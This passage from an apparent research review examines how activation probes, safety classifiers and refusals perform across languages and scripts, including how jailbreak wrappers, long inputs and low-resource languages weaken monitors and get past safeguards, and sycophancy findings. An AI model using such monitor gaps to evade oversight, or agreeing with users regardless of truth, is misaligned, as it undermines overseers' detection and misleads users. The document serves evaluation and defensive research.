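The drop from the easy set to XSTest has several possible causes besides the wording of the harmless prompts. One is the change of layer. In Qwen, which has 28 layers, the best layer for English was 13 on the easy set and 23 on XSTest. In Aya, which has 32, it was 3 and 20. Later layers tend to be more specific to a language, and Ifebi and colleagues found that AUROC in Yoruba and Zulu fell towards chance there. Some of the loss in Amharic could therefore come from reading a late layer. Testing both sets at the same layers would show how much.

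Layer 3 is also suspiciously early for detecting harm. A model has barely begun to combine words into a request by that layer, which suggests that on the easy set the probe was using something simpler than meaning.

Both the harmless and the harmful prompts changed as well, with XSTest's harmful questions replacing AdvBench's instructions. This replacement matters because XSTest's 250 harmless questions are harder to separate from harmful questions written in the same style than from AdvBench prompts. Schwarz's directions flagged at most 1.2% of the harmless questions and separated them from AdvBench prompts with an AUROC of at least 0.996.

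The probe was also tested on translations of the same prompts it was trained on. Each Qwen activation has 3,584 numbers and there were only 450 prompts, so the probe could fit each prompt individually. If a French translation produces nearly the same activation as its English original, the probe will classify it correctly whether or not it has learned anything general about harm. The high French scores and low Amharic scores may therefore partly reflect how closely the model aligns translations in each language with the English originals. Training on half of the prompts and testing on translations of the other half would remove this problem.

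Machine translation is a particular risk with XSTest because 50 of its 250 harmless prompts depend on English words with two meanings or on figures of speech. Translated literally, a question about making someone explode with laughter may become nonsense or sound violent. Balani and Panda checked the translations by translating them back into English, but this can miss errors because a literally translated idiom can turn back into the original English.

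A rough calculation suggests that idioms cannot explain the whole drop. If all 50 such prompts became indistinguishable from harmful ones and the other 200 were unaffected, AUROC would fall from 0.997 to

0.8 × 0.997 + 0.2 × 0.5 ≈ 0.90,

which is about half of the drop in Telugu and less than a quarter of the drop in Amharic. Other translation errors could add to this. Compression may also have done more damage in languages the models know less well, and the study has no uncompressed models for comparison.

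### Missing or misread

Balani and Panda say their results challenge the conclusion of Aziz and colleagues that models often represent harm in low-resource languages but fail to act on it. They argue that the representation itself deteriorates, and that the earlier work missed this because its harmless prompts were easy to distinguish from harmful ones.

Aziz and colleagues' data show a usable signal. Harmful requests in Amharic or Khmer scored higher than ordinary instructions, and their steering method made models refuse more of them. But Schwarz's results show how little information such a signal may contain. A model that detected only the mention of weapons in an Amharic prompt would pass a test that compared harmful requests with requests for recipes, but it could not distinguish a bomb-maker's request from a historian's. Recalibrating the threshold cannot separate prompts that have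 the same score.

Balani and Panda's data show that an English-trained probe fails on Amharic look-alikes. They don't show whether the model also fails to separate them, because the study included no probe trained on Amharic.

There is some evidence that models can separate Swahili prompts better than an English probe suggests. In the same two models, Ifebi and colleagues' Swahili-trained probes reached an AUROC of at least 0.85 on closely matched prompts, while Balani and Panda's English probe reached 0.786 and 0.767. The two studies used different prompts, so the comparison is loose, but part of the loss in Swahili may come from using an English probe. No similar comparison exists for Amharic or Telugu.

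The two positions are closer than they look, because Balani and Panda accept that a weak signal can still support a useful threshold. A monitor that detects dangerous subjects may be good enough for a cooking assistant, where almost nobody asks about explosives, but it would raise constant false alarms in a hospital or a security company, where staff ask about poisons or malware every day.

### Evidence that disappears before the last token

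Balani and Panda's probes read a single position at the end of the prompt. Every word is complete by then, even in a script split into bytes, but the model may not have carried the relevant information that far.

*Before the Last Token* (Doda, 2026) found this kind of loss in jailbreaks, which wrap a harmful request in role play or other distracting text. Its last-token probes for Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and OLMo3 7B were all trained on plain harmful and harmless prompts. The last row of the table gives false alarms on the harmless XSTest questions.

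| | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | OLMo3 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests caught | 95.0% | 94.6% | 95.0% |
| Same requests in jailbreaks caught | 72.2% | 86.9% | 63.6% |
| XSTest questions flagged | 23.0% | 32.5% | 36.0% |

Doda then applied the same probes at every position. The original request could be located inside the wrapper in 279 of the missed jailbreaks, and in all 279 the probe's score was high at the request and low at the end. Making the probe larger didn't reliably help.

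Using the highest score from any position, instead of the last token's score, caught every jailbreak but also flagged every XSTest question. In Llama, XSTest questions averaged 0.229 at the last token, while their highest scores averaged 0.998. This also weakens the evidence from the 279 jailbreaks, since a high score in the middle of a prompt evidently means little.

The pattern of activations across the whole prompt was more informative. Doda fitted one statistical model to activation sequences from harmful training prompts and another to those from harmless ones, then checked which model fitted a new prompt better. This method caught 90% to 95% of the missed jailbreaks and flagged 6% to 15% of the XSTest questions. Doda presents it as a diagnostic tool rather than a finished monitor.

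The same approach could be applied to Amharic. If Balani and Panda's probe gave high scores at the harmful words of an Amharic prompt but low scores at the end, the model would have detected the harm but not retained that information to the end of the prompt. This would count as detection only if the probe also gave low scores at the corresponding words of harmless look-alikes.

Other reading positions work better for other tasks. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, compared several ways of reading Llama 3.3 70B's activations to detect conversations where a bad answer could do serious damage. Probes that read only the last token consistently did poorly, and those that used a plain or weighted average over all the tokens did best. This makes sense if the stakes depend on details spread through a conversation.

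A direction also depends on how it was built. In four small models, Llorente-Saguer computed directions at the same layer from the last token and from the maximum over tokens. The two directions were 73° apart on average, but each still ranked prompts with an AUROC of at least 0.91 when used with the other reading method.

### What longer token sequences could do

Heavy splitting adds positions without adding content, which could affect the three readings differently. The following example is hypothetical, and no study in this section tested it on byte-split text.

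In a hypothetical example, an English prompt has 20 words of one token each, and the probe's score at each token includes random noise with a standard deviation of 1. In a harmful prompt, four words reveal the harm, and the score is 5 points higher at each of them. In another script, the tokenizer splits every word into nine one-byte tokens, and the extra 5 points appear only at the last byte of those four words, where the model can first identify them.

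| | English, 20 tokens | Split script, 180 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Average score, harmful prompt | 20 ÷ 20 = 1.00 | 20 ÷ 180 = 0.11 |
| Standard deviation of the average | 0.22 | 0.07 |
| AUROC of the average | 0.999 | 0.85 |
| Harmless prompts with a maximum above 3.09 | 2% | 16% |

Averaging the probe's scores across positions works worst, because the signal shrinks by a factor of nine and the noise only by a factor of three. The average therefore ranks harmful prompts above harmless ones less reliably. A threshold of 0.5 set on English would catch 99% of harmful prompts in English and practically none in the other script. Taking the maximum still catches nearly every harmful prompt, but each extra position adds another chance of a false alarm. Reading only the last token avoids both problems, though the model has to carry the information across up to 180 positions instead of 20.

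In real data, neighbouring positions usually have similar scores, which would reduce the number of extra false alarms. If the model's activations still represented the harmful word for several tokens afterwards and the score stayed high, the average would fall less.

Schwarz tested something similar in English by inserting a space or an underscore between the letters of 151 matched prompt pairs, which greatly increases the number of tokens. With Qwen2.5 32B, AUROC fell from 0.824 to 0.732 with spaces and 0.721 with underscores. The model itself still picked the more harmful prompt in a pair about 98% of the time. Because all the prompts were in English, a shortage of training text in the language cannot explain the drop.

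Schwarz's probe read only the first 64 tokens, and every altered prompt was longer than that, which may explain some or all of the loss. The cutoff is also a problem for heavily split scripts, because 64 tokens hold about 50 English words but only seven nine-byte words if each byte takes one token.

### Probes in deployed models

Google DeepMind's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* provides direct evidence of dilution, though from long documents rather than heavy splitting. Researchers trained probes on short prompts to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, then hid such requests in very large amounts of harmless code. A probe that averaged over all tokens missed 13.7% of the short attacks and 99.1% of the long ones. One probe that used maximum scores missed none of the long attacks, but its false alarm rate on harmless traffic rose from 1.1% for short prompts to 82.1% for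 long ones.

The researchers' preferred design computes a weighted average within each window of ten tokens and takes the highest result. It missed 3.0% of the long attacks and flagged 1.2% of the long harmless prompts. The findings informed the probes that Google now uses in Gemini. Splitting a word into nine bytes lengthens a prompt far less than adding hundreds of thousands of tokens of code, so splitting should have a much smaller effect.

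A fixed window could still cause trouble, because it covers less text in a heavily split script. Ten tokens hold about eight English words, but only about three Telugu words with Gemma 2's tokenizer and one with Llama 3's. The researchers also tested a moving average that gives the current token half the weight and each earlier token half the weight of the one after it. In byte-split Telugu, seven eighths of the weight would fall on the last three tokens, which make up one character.

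Anthropic has also tested a probe on live traffic. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks conversations with Claude Sonnet 4.5 for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe, trained on scores averaged over 16 tokens, monitors every exchange. When its score is high enough, a separate language model examines the exchange, and the system combines the two scores to decide whether to block it. In a month-long trial starting in December 2025, the probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second model, and the whole system flagged 0.05%.

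Neither paper breaks down its main results by language, so they don't show how well the probes work on Amharic, Khmer or Telugu. Total rates would hardly change if a probe failed in a script that makes up a tiny share of traffic. The two-stage design protects better against false alarms than against misses. If the probe scores harmless Telugu too high, the second model can correct the error, but it never receives harmful Telugu that the probe scores too low.

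Developers could look for such a problem without labelled examples by comparing how often the probe escalates traffic in each script. If the rate were 5.5% overall but close to zero in Amharic, the most likely explanations would be that Amharic users rarely discuss sensitive subjects or that the probe scores Amharic text too low. Testing the probe on a few dozen harmful prompts written by Amharic speakers would help developers tell which.

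## Safety behaviour by language and script

Most outside researchers can't read the activations of Claude, GPT or Gemini, so they can only send these models harmful requests in different languages and study the answers.

### What answers reveal

A model that gives a harmful answer may have missed the harm, or may have detected it and answered anyway. An irrelevant or garbled answer often means that the model didn't understand the request, but it may have understood and been unable to write a coherent reply. A refusal is also ambiguous, because a model can refuse after detecting one alarming word in a sentence it otherwise couldn't understand.

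A simple calculation shows how much answers can reveal. Let u be the share of harmful requests that the model understands, r the share of those that it recognises as harmful, and a the share of recognised requests that it refuses. If every request it doesn't understand leads to an off-target answer, or deflection, then

deflections = 1 − u

refusals = u × r × a

harmful answers = u × (1 − r × a).

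Counting answers shows what share of harmful requests a model understands and what share of those it refuses. It doesn't show whether the model answered the rest because it failed to recognise them as harmful or despite recognising them. A model that refuses 40% of the harmful requests it understands may recognise only 40% as harmful and refuse all of those, or recognise all of them and refuse 40%. A probe could flag every one of these requests in the second case but not in the first.

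### From 2023 to TukaBench

In 2023, Yong, Menghini and Bach found that translating harmful English requests into languages with little text online could get past GPT-4's safeguards. One of these languages, Zulu, uses Latin letters, so the problem didn't depend on an unfamiliar script. Deng and colleagues found substantially more unsafe answers in lower-resource languages. Dan, Beniwal and Hartvigsen (2026) recount in *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* that Deng and colleagues considered both deliberate attacks and users who simply wrote in their own language.

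Akinode, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TukaBench*, tested newer models in English and seven African languages, of which only Amharic uses a non-Latin script. They used three sets of harmful prompts:

- 100 prompts from a standard English benchmark, translated literally
- the same 100 prompts, adapted to African settings before translation
- 343 prompts about local forms of harm, such as mobile-money fraud, which people in Nigeria wrote in English and native speakers then translated and adapted.

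GPT-4.1 labelled each response as a harmful answer, a refusal or a deflection (an irrelevant, incomplete or evasive response). The table shows how the rate of each label changed from English to the average of six African languages, excluding isiXhosa.

| Model | Harmful answers | Deflections | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 5.8% → 9.3% | 3.5% → 7.6% | 90.7% → 83.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.1% → 2.4% | 21.9% → 44.0% | 76.0% → 53.6% |
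| Claude Opus 4.8 | 10.9% → 7.5% | 8.4% → 12.6% | 80.7% → 79.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 9.4% → 10.8% | 7.3% → 25.8% | 83.2% → 63.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.9% → 32.6% | 5.0% → 24.0% | 81.0% → 43.4% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 15.4% → 16.6% | 2.7% → 14.6% | 81.9% → 68.8% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 5.4% → 7.9% | 3.9% → 14.8% | 90.7% → 77.3% |
| Average of 16 models | 15.8% → 17.2% | 6.1% → 20.1% | 78.1% → 62.7% |

Deflections rose in 15 of the 16 models, while harmful answers rose in 10 and fell in 6. Gemini 3.1 Pro deflected 22% of the English requests, which it almost certainly understood, so some of its deflections must have been evasive rather than failures to understand.

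A high deflection rate is also poor protection because it may not last as models improve. Between xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4.3, deflections of the locally written Amharic prompts fell from 50% to 27%. Refusals rose from 37% to 54%, but so did harmful answers, from 13% to 18%.

### Amharic and the tokenizer hypothesis

Among the languages in Latin script, those with more text online generally had fewer harmful answers and fewer deflections. Swahili, which has the most, did best. Amharic didn't fit this pattern. Akinode and colleagues place it in a similar resource tier to Hausa, but models deflected Amharic prompts much more often overall. The table gives harmful answers followed by deflections, averaged over the nine models with detailed results.

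| Language | Literal translations | Adapted prompts | Locally written prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 6%, 2% | 17%, 7% | 22%, 8% |
| Swahili | 9%, 5% | 18%, 15% | 21%, 13% |
| Hausa | 14%, 9% | 19%, 18% | 20%, 17% |
| Yoruba | 22%, 16% | 25%, 22% | 21%, 24% |
| Amharic | 11%, 7% | 18%, 22% | 16%, 37% |

Akinode and colleagues suggest that models deflect Amharic prompts mainly because of the script, since heavy splitting of Ge'ez may make the prompts harder to understand. They did not test this hypothesis, and their results support it only partly. Models deflected Amharic more than twice as often as Hausa on the locally written prompts, but slightly less often than Hausa on the literal translations, even though the tokenizers split Ge'ez heavily in both sets.

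Splitting could still contribute if it mainly affects local names and institutions, which a model may have rarely seen in training and may have to assemble from bytes. But the tokenizer can't be the only influence. GPT-4o deflected 44% of the locally written Amharic prompts and GPT-5.2 deflected 31%, although the two models probably share a tokenizer.

Differences between translators may also have affected the comparison. In each language, one person corrected the literal and adapted prompts, while another handled all the locally written ones. Some of the increase in Amharic from 22% to 37% could therefore come from the second translator's wording.

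There is better evidence that the models had trouble understanding the prompts, whatever the cause. Akinode and colleagues also translated 100 harmless prompts, and the eight models tested on them deflected 13% in English, 24% in Hausa and 31% in Amharic. Mixing English into the locally written prompts, as many bilingual speakers do, made the Amharic ones easier for models to follow. On those Amharic prompts, GPT-5.2's deflections fell from 31% to 15%, its refusals rose from 57% to 76%, and its harmful answers fell slightly, from 12% to 9%. GPT-5.2 therefore seems able to refuse many of these requests when it understands them.

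However, the same eight models deflected only 7% of the literally translated harmful prompts in Amharic, compared with 31% of the harmless ones. If they struggled equally with both sets, some of the refusals must have been reactions to alarming words in requests the models didn't fully understand. The judge may also have caused part of the difference. Its published instructions describe the prompt as a harmful request, which could have led it to mislabel ordinary answers to harmless prompts. It recorded refusals for a surprisingly high 48% of the harmless English prompts.

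### What native speakers found

To check the automatic labels, Akinode and colleagues asked three native speakers of each of six languages to label five models' responses to 50 harmful prompts. The first three columns of figures come from the majority labels. The last column gives refusals as a share of responses that weren't deflections, which estimates r × a.

| Language | Refusals | Harmful answers | Deflections | Refusals, excluding deflections |
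|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 61.6% | 29.2% | 9.2% | 68% |
| Hausa | 42.8% | 47.6% | 9.6% | 47% |
| Chichewa | 36.4% | 41.6% | 22.0% | 47% |
| Yoruba | 26.8% | 34.4% | 38.8% | 44% |
| Igbo | 26.8% | 22.0% | 51.2% | 55% |
| Amharic | 15.2% | 21.6% | 63.2% | 41% |

A test that counted only harmful answers would rank Amharic as the safest of the six languages, although the models refused least often in it. Once deflections are excluded, Amharic looks much like Hausa. With only 92 Amharic responses left, the difference between 41% and 47% could easily be chance. Most of the gap between the two languages therefore seems to come from how often the models gave a relevant response, rather than how often those responses were refusals. This assumes that the requests the models understood were about equally hard to refuse in both languages.

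The Amharic labels are less certain than the others. All three annotators disagreed on 36 of the 250 Amharic responses, and the percentages appear to include these cases. If all 36 were counted as deflections, removing them would lower the deflection rate from 63% to 57%.

### Errors in the measurements

GPT-4.1's judgments matched the native speakers' on 80% of the Swahili responses but only 57% of the Amharic ones. Newer judges were only slightly better in Amharic, with 63% for Gemini 3.5 and 60% for Claude Opus 5.

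The errors probably make models look safer in Amharic than they are. For the four models in both the human check and the detailed automatic results, GPT-4.1 recorded refusals in 43% of responses to the locally written Amharic prompts, the hardest of the three sets by its own labels. The native speakers recorded refusals in only 15% of the responses they examined. The Swahili figures were much closer, at 66% and 58%. The 50 prompts in the human check may have been harder than average, but that wouldn't explain why the gap was so much larger in Amharic. The judge in Aziz and colleagues' study mostly erred in the same direction.

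Machine translation is another source of error. Dan and colleagues warn that it can add toxic content to a text or hide toxic content that was already there. A mistranslated prompt may also lose the harmful part of the request, so a model can answer it without producing anything harmful. Akinode and colleagues reduced this risk by having native speakers correct every translation, whereas Aziz and colleagues relied on Google Translate.

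Even a perfect translation can miss harms that people encounter locally. Adapting the benchmark prompts to African settings raised the share of harmful answers from 11% to 18% in Amharic and from 6% to 17% in English, so much of the effect comes from the content of the requests rather than the language. Akinode and colleagues also deliberately made the locally written prompts harder by removing those that GPT-5.2 easily refused.

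### What developers report

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of the same model with different safeguards, includes safety tests in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian. Five of these languages use non-Latin scripts, but all five have plenty of text online. The tests don't include Ge'ez, Burmese, Khmer or Telugu script.

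Across all seven languages, the model without a system prompt gave harmless responses to 94.67% of harmful requests and refused 0% of harmless ones. With the instructions used on Anthropic's website, those rates were 99.53% and 0.34%. Anthropic doesn't give rates for each language, so a weakness in one of them could go unnoticed. If each language made up a seventh of the prompts, the 94.7% average could come from 99.3% in six languages and 67% in the other.

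Anthropic's scoring also doesn't distinguish refusals from failures to understand. It counts a response as harmless if it doesn't help with the requested harm, so an irrelevant answer would count. By that standard, 97.6% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's responses in TukaBench's African languages would be harmless, although the model refused only 53.6% of the requests.

Anthropic tests general knowledge in far more languages than it uses for these safety tests. Fable 5.1 averaged 94.0% on a 42-language exam that includes Yoruba, Igbo and Chichewa, and 93.0% on another that covers English and ten Indian languages, including Telugu and Odia. These scores suggest that comprehension may be less of a problem for this model, but the exams don't measure whether it refuses harmful requests in those languages.

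OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives even less information about language. Its sections on harmful requests, jailbreaks, health, hallucinations and alignment don't name the languages tested. Many of the safety tests use conversations based on real traffic, so they may include several languages. OpenAI mainly reports the share of responses that its policies allow, so a harmless but irrelevant answer in Amharic would count as a success.

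For the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), OpenAI worked with outside researchers to measure the model's reading comprehension and reasoning in Amharic, Hausa, Northern Sotho, Swahili and Yoruba. The tests did not measure whether the model refused harmful requests in these languages.

Both companies ran their main tests of harmful requests without the extra safeguards they use in deployment, which for Anthropic include real-time probes. The results therefore measure the models' own refusals and don't show whether a probe would catch the harmful requests that the models answer.

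## Whether splitting or scarce training data is the cause

When a probe or a refusal fails in a language such as Amharic, the cause could be heavy splitting or scarce training text. If splitting is the cause, a better tokenizer could improve the safety tools. If the model was trained on too little Amharic, a better tokenizer would reduce the compute needed to process the language but would not make the probe more accurate.

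### The two explanations

The argument that splitting weakens safety readings needs four premises:

1. The tokenizer cuts words into many pieces, often single bytes.
2. The model joins the pieces late or not at all, so it has no usable meaning for some words.
3. The meaning is still missing at the layer and position where the safety tool reads.
4. The missing words are the ones that distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones.

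Whether a tokenizer splits a script this finely depends on the model. Mehta and colleagues found that a Qwen model failed to recover many of the words they tested in low-resource languages, which suggests that the model never joins the pieces of some words. But the model may never have learned those words because it was trained on too little text in those languages, which would explain the result just as well.

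Less is known about whether missing words affect the tools. Most probes read the final token in the middle or later layers, where the model has had enough layers to join most word pieces. A missing word should matter most for look-alike prompts, where one or two words can separate a harmless question from a harmful one.

Scarce training text, rather than splitting, may cause the weak readings from safety features and probes. When a script has little training text, the tokenizer learns few merges for it and so splits its words heavily, and the model has few chances to learn those words.

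A correlation between splitting and failure can't distinguish these explanations. Suppose every quantity is rescaled to have a standard deviation of 1. The correlation between splitting and a probe's loss of accuracy is then

r = b + c × ρ,

where b is the direct effect of splitting, c is the direct effect of scarcity, and ρ is the correlation between splitting and scarcity. If splitting has no effect (b = 0), while c = 0.8 and ρ = 0.74, the correlation is still 0.59.

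Both explanations could also be partly right. Scarce text may cause the splitting, which then weakens the readings. In that case, a better tokenizer would help, even though scarce text was the original cause.

### A regression on nine languages

In *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, Balani and Panda tried to statistically separate the effects of splitting and scarce training data. For each of nine languages, they measured how far their English probe's AUROC fell when look-alike prompts replaced easy ones. They also counted the tokens in each translation per word of English, so they didn't have to decide what counts as a word in Telugu or Mandarin.

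The table shows how strongly each factor correlates with the fall in AUROC. Resource level has three steps, and translation quality is a score for how closely the prompts match the originals when translated back into English. The number in brackets is the probability that a correlation at least that strong would arise by chance.

| Factor | Held fixed | Qwen2.5 7B | Aya Expanse 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
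| Fertility | Nothing | 0.59 (0.093) | 0.72 (0.029) |
| Resource level | Translation quality | 0.70 (0.038) | 0.71 (0.032) |
| Resource level | Translation quality and fertility | 0.28 (0.465) | 0.42 (0.261) |
| Fertility | Translation quality and resource level | 0.56 (0.118) | 0.55 (0.128) |

Once the regression includes both fertility and resource level, neither is significant. Balani and Panda therefore call fertility a correlate of the drop rather than an established cause.

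Nine languages are too few for a stronger conclusion. With two factors held fixed, a correlation has to exceed about 0.75 to be significant at the 5% level, so the analysis could easily miss a large effect. An 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.55 would require about 26 languages.

The published p-values are also slightly too low. They match the formula for a simple correlation, which doesn't account for the factors held fixed. Accounting for them raises the p-value for resource level, with only translation quality held fixed, from 0.038 to about 0.056 in Qwen and from 0.032 to about 0.049 in Aya.

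Both measures are crude. Telugu, Swahili and Amharic share the lowest resource level, even if the models were trained on much more text in one than in another. Fertility may partly reflect that difference and so look more important than it is. Fertility also doesn't distinguish whole characters from byte fragments, so the regression could miss damage that only fragments cause.

Translation quality doesn't fully explain why AUROC fell more in some languages than in others. Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese have almost the same translation score, but AUROC fell by 0.208 in Telugu, 0.039 in Arabic and 0.019 in Vietnamese.

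### Comparing matched languages

Comparing languages that match on one factor but differ on the other can be more informative. In Qwen, Hindi takes 5.3 tokens per English word and Amharic takes 5.2, yet AUROC fell by 0.069 in Hindi and 0.416 in Amharic. Hindi has much more text online, so this comparison favours scarce training data over splitting as the cause.

But the match is only approximate. Qwen's tokenizers split Hindi mostly into whole characters but break much of Amharic into single bytes. Hindi and Amharic also don't match in Aya, where Hindi takes 3.9 tokens per English word and Amharic takes 8.1.

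AUROC fell by almost the same amount in Telugu (0.208) and Swahili (0.204), although tokenizers treat their scripts very differently. Telugu takes 8.2 tokens per English word in Qwen, the most of any language in the study, while Swahili uses plain Latin letters, which can't break into byte fragments. A drop of this size therefore doesn't require byte fragments. Splitting could still have caused the drop in Telugu if Qwen was trained on more Telugu than Swahili and would otherwise have handled Telugu better.

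Refusal rates are not clearly higher for Latin-script languages either. Aziz and colleagues found that Qwen2.5 7B refused 22.9% of harmful prompts in Swahili, which is written in Latin letters, and 41.4% in Sinhala, which has its own script. Gemma 2 9B instead refused more in Swahili (86.2%) than in Sinhala (67.0%).

The models also refused many harmless prompts in some languages. Qwen, for example, refused 39.8% of those in Yoruba. The table therefore gives selectivity, calculated from the reported refusal rates as harmful minus harmless refusals, in percentage points.

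| Low-resource languages | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili (Latin letters) | 13.9 | 85.2 | 37.8 |
| Yoruba (Latin letters) | 3.7 | 36.2 | 11.0 |
| Average of these two | 8.8 | 60.7 | 24.4 |
| Average of Amharic, Burmese, Khmer and Sinhala | 18.5 | 59.9 | 27.7 |

If splitting were the main cause of weak refusals, the two Latin-script languages, Swahili and Yoruba, should do better on average than the other four. They did slightly better in Gemma and worse in Qwen and Llama. But the two differ so much that their average is weak evidence. Refusals also measure what the model does, rather than what a probe could detect.

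Ivanova's results allow a comparison among languages written in Cyrillic. Ivanova lists each language's resource class on a scale from 0 to 5 and calculates silhouette scores, which are higher when Qwen2.5 14B better separates harmful from harmless prompts.

| Language | Resource class | Harmful requests answered | Silhouette score |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 5 | 4.9% | 0.356 |
| Belarusian (Cyrillic) | 3 | 24.7% | 0.169 |
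| Yoruba (Latin letters) | 2 | 61.5% | 0.085 |
| Tajik (Cyrillic) | 1 | 92.0% | 0.065 |
| Bashkir (Cyrillic) | 1 | 87.9% | 0.046 |

Belarusian and Tajik share a script, but the model answered almost four times as many harmful requests in Tajik. The model's compliance rate follows resource class throughout the table. Ivanova didn't measure fertility, though, and Tajik and Bashkir use several letters that Russian lacks, so the tokenizer may split their words more than Belarusian ones. Belarusian is also closely related to Russian, and the model may be applying what it learned from the much larger amount of Russian text.

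Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, studied a different safety-related direction in 31 languages. They gave Qwen3-32B translated questions, sometimes with instructions to play a character. They then subtracted the model's average activation when playing a character from its average activation when answering as an ordinary assistant. Researchers use the resulting direction to monitor and correct models that slip into a role, a tendency that some jailbreaks exploit.

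The cosine similarity between a language's direction and the English one ranged from 0.911 in Spanish to 0.378 in Swahili. It tended to rise with the language's share of web pages (rank correlation 0.77), and the trend held when Yoo and colleagues controlled for fertility. Splitting may still have a separate effect, but Swahili, which had the lowest similarity, is written in Latin letters. Web share doesn't fully predict similarity either, since Chinese has one of the largest shares but a similarity of only 0.621.

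Comparing sentences within one language avoids most differences in training text. Karne compared Serbian sentences written in Cyrillic and Latin script. The Cyrillic versions used 5.4 more tokens on average. Sentences with a larger difference in token count tended to share fewer features between the two scripts, but the correlation was weak (−0.17) and accounts for about 3% of the variation.

Karne concludes that tokenization is not a meaningful cause of the differences between scripts. But the test was unlikely to detect an effect, because Gemma's tokenizer splits both scripts only lightly. The difference in token count also grows with sentence length, so it is a poor measure of how finely the tokenizer splits each word.

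A tokenizer can also split Latin-script languages heavily. In *CREST*, Bansal and Mishra (2025) trained a safety classifier on 13 languages with plenty of text and tested it on 11 others. The classifier is a separate model of about half a billion parameters that reads the text directly, not a probe inside a chat model.

Icelandic had the lowest average F1 of the 11 languages, at 0.826, below Sinhala (0.841), Thai (0.847) and Georgian (0.850). Bansal and Mishra attribute this to Icelandic's complex word forms, which they say lead to heavy splitting. They don't report token counts or compare them with the amount of Icelandic text, so this explanation is a hypothesis. Script made almost no difference. The six languages written in Latin letters had an average F1 of 0.849, and the other five had an average of 0.846.

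### The claim that splitting drives sycophancy

Shah, Singh and colleagues (2026) blame splitting most strongly, in *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure*. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users whether or not they are right. The researchers tested six models with 7 to 24 billion parameters in 38 languages, on subjects from diets to tax evasion. For each prompt, they recorded whether the model rated an answer that agreed with the user as more likely than one that disagreed or refused.

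The table shows how often the models preferred the agreeing answer. The last column covers Assamese, Burmese, Khmer, Lao and Odia, which the researchers describe as virtually absent from the usual instruction training.

| Model | High-resource | Low-resource | Virtually absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.1% | 31.5% | 35.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 26.3% | 42.5% | 45.2% |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 37.3% | 46.6% | 55.3% |
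| Mistral 7B | 28.0% | 52.8% | 57.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 26.0% | 26.9% | 39.2% |
| Sarvam-M | 20.5% | 19.5% | 56.8% |

Shah and colleagues found that sycophancy rose with fertility in the general-purpose models and call fertility a driver of the failure. They regard the results for Gemma 3 and Sarvam-M as causal evidence. They report that both models have tokenizers suited to Indian scripts, and that neither was much more sycophantic in the low-resource group, which is mostly South Asian languages.

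But a developer who builds a tokenizer for Indian languages usually trains the model on more Indian text as well. Shah and colleagues themselves attribute the same two exceptions to training data coverage. Their fertility analysis is a rank correlation that doesn't hold resource level fixed, so it can't show whether splitting or scarce training data matters.

A separate regression adds language family and script to resource level, which raises the share of variation explained from 32–72% to 61–91%. This is weak evidence that script matters, because 13 of the study's 18 scripts are each represented by only one language. If the regression has a separate term for each script, those 13 terms fit their languages' results exactly, whatever the cause.

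The fertility figures are unreliable too, because they count tokens per space-separated word. This overstates fertility in Khmer, Lao and Burmese, three of the five languages in the group with the most sycophancy. It also overstates fertility in Thai, Chinese and Japanese, which are in the high-resource group, so the error could strengthen or weaken the correlation.

The way the study compares answers may itself depend on splitting. It adds up the log-probabilities of an answer's tokens and divides by their number. In this hypothetical example, the total probability of each answer is the same in both scripts, but the answers don't split equally:

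| Answer | Total log-probability | English tokens | Average | Split-script tokens | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees | −20 | 10 | −2.00 | 40 | −0.50 |
| Disagrees | −24 | 15 | −1.60 | 45 | −0.53 |

The answer with the higher average is taken as the model's choice, so the model appears to disagree in English and agree in the other script. Dividing by the number of bytes in the answer instead would make the score independent of the tokenizer.

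A model that understood neither answer might also choose almost at random, which would move its rate towards 50%. In the virtually absent languages, four of the six models had rates between 45% and 57%. Random choice can't explain the rates above 70% that some models reached on safety-critical subjects in languages such as Khmer and Lao. But the increase from high-resource to virtually absent languages was about as large on harmless subjects as on dangerous ones (18.2 and 19.8 points, respectively, in Qwen). This suggests a general loss of comprehension, or a flaw in the scoring, at least as much as a failure of safety training.

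### Changing the tokenizer

Studies of general ability have the same difficulty with correlations. *The Token Tax* reports that higher fertility was associated with lower accuracy in all 50 of its regressions, which covered ten models and five subjects, though the association was statistically significant in only 24. It warns that the relationship probably combines direct effects of tokenization with effects of training data.

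Studies that separate the tokenizer from the training text have less consistent results. *LAMB* (2026) compares models of the Latin language and finds that those with lower fertility usually score better, with a correlation of −0.94 between fertility and score for identifying parts of speech. But its own model, whose tokenizer was trained on different text from the model itself, has the highest fertility of the Latin-specific models and also the highest scores.

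*TokEval* (2026) even finds a case where more splitting goes with better results. It measures how well models predict text in 215 languages, 184 of which appear in neither the tokenizer's nor the model's training data. Across these languages, tokenizers with higher fertility tended to give better predictions (correlation −0.57 with bits per byte, where lower is better). Cutting the tokenizer's training languages from 30 to six also improved predictions slightly. *TokEval* attributes this to byte fallback. Single bytes occur throughout the training text, so a model may handle them better than longer tokens it has rarely seen.

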